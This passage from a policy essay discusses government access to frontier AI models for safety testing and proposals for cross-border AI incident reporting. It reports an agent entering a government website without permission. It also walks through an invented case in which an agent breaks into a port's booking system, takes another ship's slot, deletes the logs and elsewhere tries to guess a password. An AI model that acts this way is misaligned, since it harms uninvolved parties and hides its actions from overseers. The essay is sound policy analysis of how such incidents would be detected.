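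Japan could have used the time spent on the negotiations to prepare. Takahiro Anno, an opposition leader, complained that the British government took about a week after Mythos appeared to call on banks to act, while Japan's prime minister took about five weeks to issue instructions (Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026)). The Japanese safety institute's memorandum with Anthropic did not solve the problem, because it covers information about testing methods and does not promise access to a model.

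Japan also won only a limited kind of access. RUSI distinguishes between governments that assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to find flaws in their own systems. Japan's banks were defenders. A bank that runs Mythos on its own network learns where the network is weak, but little about whether Mythos would deceive the people supervising it.

Years of experience did not guarantee Britain access to new models either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. One of those officials defended this as normal policy for models from American companies, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

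The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time ENISA began testing, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Britain regained early access to AI models in October after its ministers lobbied Washington (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He would not promise that the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

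A paper from the University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments and not to rely on commercial contracts. Informal promises offer less protection. The one Japan received covered a single model, and ten days after Japan got access to it, Washington barred foreigners from the newer ones. A written agreement would be harder to break, but Washington would want something in return. Britain can offer skilled testers, and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage says it has more of them than the American institute. Washington also has a commercial reason to agree, because American companies lose foreign customers if access can vanish overnight, as President Macron argued at the G7 summit (Newsday (2026)).

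Countries with few testers have less to offer, but they can practise testing on open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once someone has downloaded them. This builds skill but doesn't show a ministry what the newest closed model can do. The ministry still depends on other people's results for that, and it can judge those results better if its own staff have run similar tests.

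### Telling other countries about failures

Testing before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about failures in use. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries pilot a programme for reporting AI incidents. They would try out secure ways to share what governments, businesses and other users had learned, including from near misses. A wider system could follow once they knew what worked (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*).

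Wong took the idea from aviation. When an aircraft has an accident or a serious near miss, international rules require the country where it happened to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Many countries also let pilots report their own mistakes in confidence. Airlines can therefore fix a fault after a near miss, before it causes a crash.

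This is harder for AI than for aviation. A crashed aircraft is visible and its registration shows where it came from, whereas the victim of an AI agent may see only strange network traffic. The developer usually holds the most useful records, and no treaty obliges it to share them with the country harmed.

Awareness across borders is already needed. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics without permission. At the forum the newspaper was covering, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How called for channels that stay open "even when competition is intense". The forum was about ties with China, so he presumably wanted more than an arrangement among allies.

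AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with officials in 16 Asian countries, had raised the problem before the summer's break-ins. At the New Delhi summit in February, it held a session on "crisis diplomacy", or how governments deal with one another in an emergency. The speakers discussed a faked recording that damages relations between two countries before anyone can check it, and an automated system that operates in one country, runs on computers in another and harms a third.

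AI Safety Asia (2026) concluded that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis, as they do in pandemics, but lack a working connection between the people who evaluate AI systems in each country. Joint tests help, because a regulator is more likely to call a foreign colleague whose work is familiar. This is plausible, but AI Safety Asia was describing its own event, and a discussion among experts does not show that these contacts would work in an emergency.

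### An invented incident

Suppose a shipping company in Singapore uses an American developer's AI agent to arrange deliveries, and the agent runs in a data centre in Ireland. One night the agent can't get a slot for a ship at the port of Mombasa in Kenya. It breaks into the port's booking system, takes another ship's slot and deletes the record of what it did. The change corrupts other bookings, and by morning lorries are queuing at the gates.

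| Day | Who learns what | Whom they tell | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday night | The developer's monitoring software flags odd behaviour | Nobody, because no person has read the alert | The developer does not know that anyone has come to harm |
| Saturday | Port staff find the break-in and suspect a criminal | Kenya's cyber response team | Nobody in Kenya has a reason to contact an AI developer |
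| Monday | An engineer in California reads the alert and stops the agent | The customer in Singapore | No international rule requires a warning to Kenya |
| Wednesday | The EU's AI Office receives a first report, if the developer treats the case as a serious disruption of infrastructure | Possibly other EU authorities | Lawyers may dispute whether harm in Kenya counts, and the Office can't freely pass on confidential reports |

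The port's staff are the first to know that something is wrong, but they don't know the cause. The engineer learns the cause two days later, without knowing what damage it did. Someone has to combine their accounts, but no one is currently responsible for doing so.

Kenya's cyber team might manage it alone. Such teams already exchange warnings about ordinary hacking, so Kenya's could trace the intrusion to the Irish data centre and ask who rented the computers. That could take days, and by then the developer may have switched the same agent back on for other customers. Kenya also belongs to the Network of testing institutes, but the members meet to compare methods and have no agreed procedure for emergencies. The Kenyan envoy could telephone London, but the British testers could study the agent only if they had access to its model.

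Suppose that three weeks earlier the same agent had tried to guess a password at a warehouse in Rotterdam and failed. Nobody was harmed, so the staff changed the password and told no one. If the Netherlands and Kenya had both belonged to a pilot like Wong's, the warehouse could have reported the attempt, and the Kenyan team could have compared that report with its own case on Saturday. The pilot would not need the US government's approval for this, because victims and customers can report an incident even if the developer does not. Their reports would not explain why the agent did it, because the developer has the records needed to find out.

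Members of the pilot would also have to protect the people who report. A company will hesitate to describe a near miss in Singapore if a regulator in Brussels can use the description to fine it. A report about an unrepaired weakness would also be useful to criminals, so governments may send the details only to countries whose security they trust, which might exclude Kenya.
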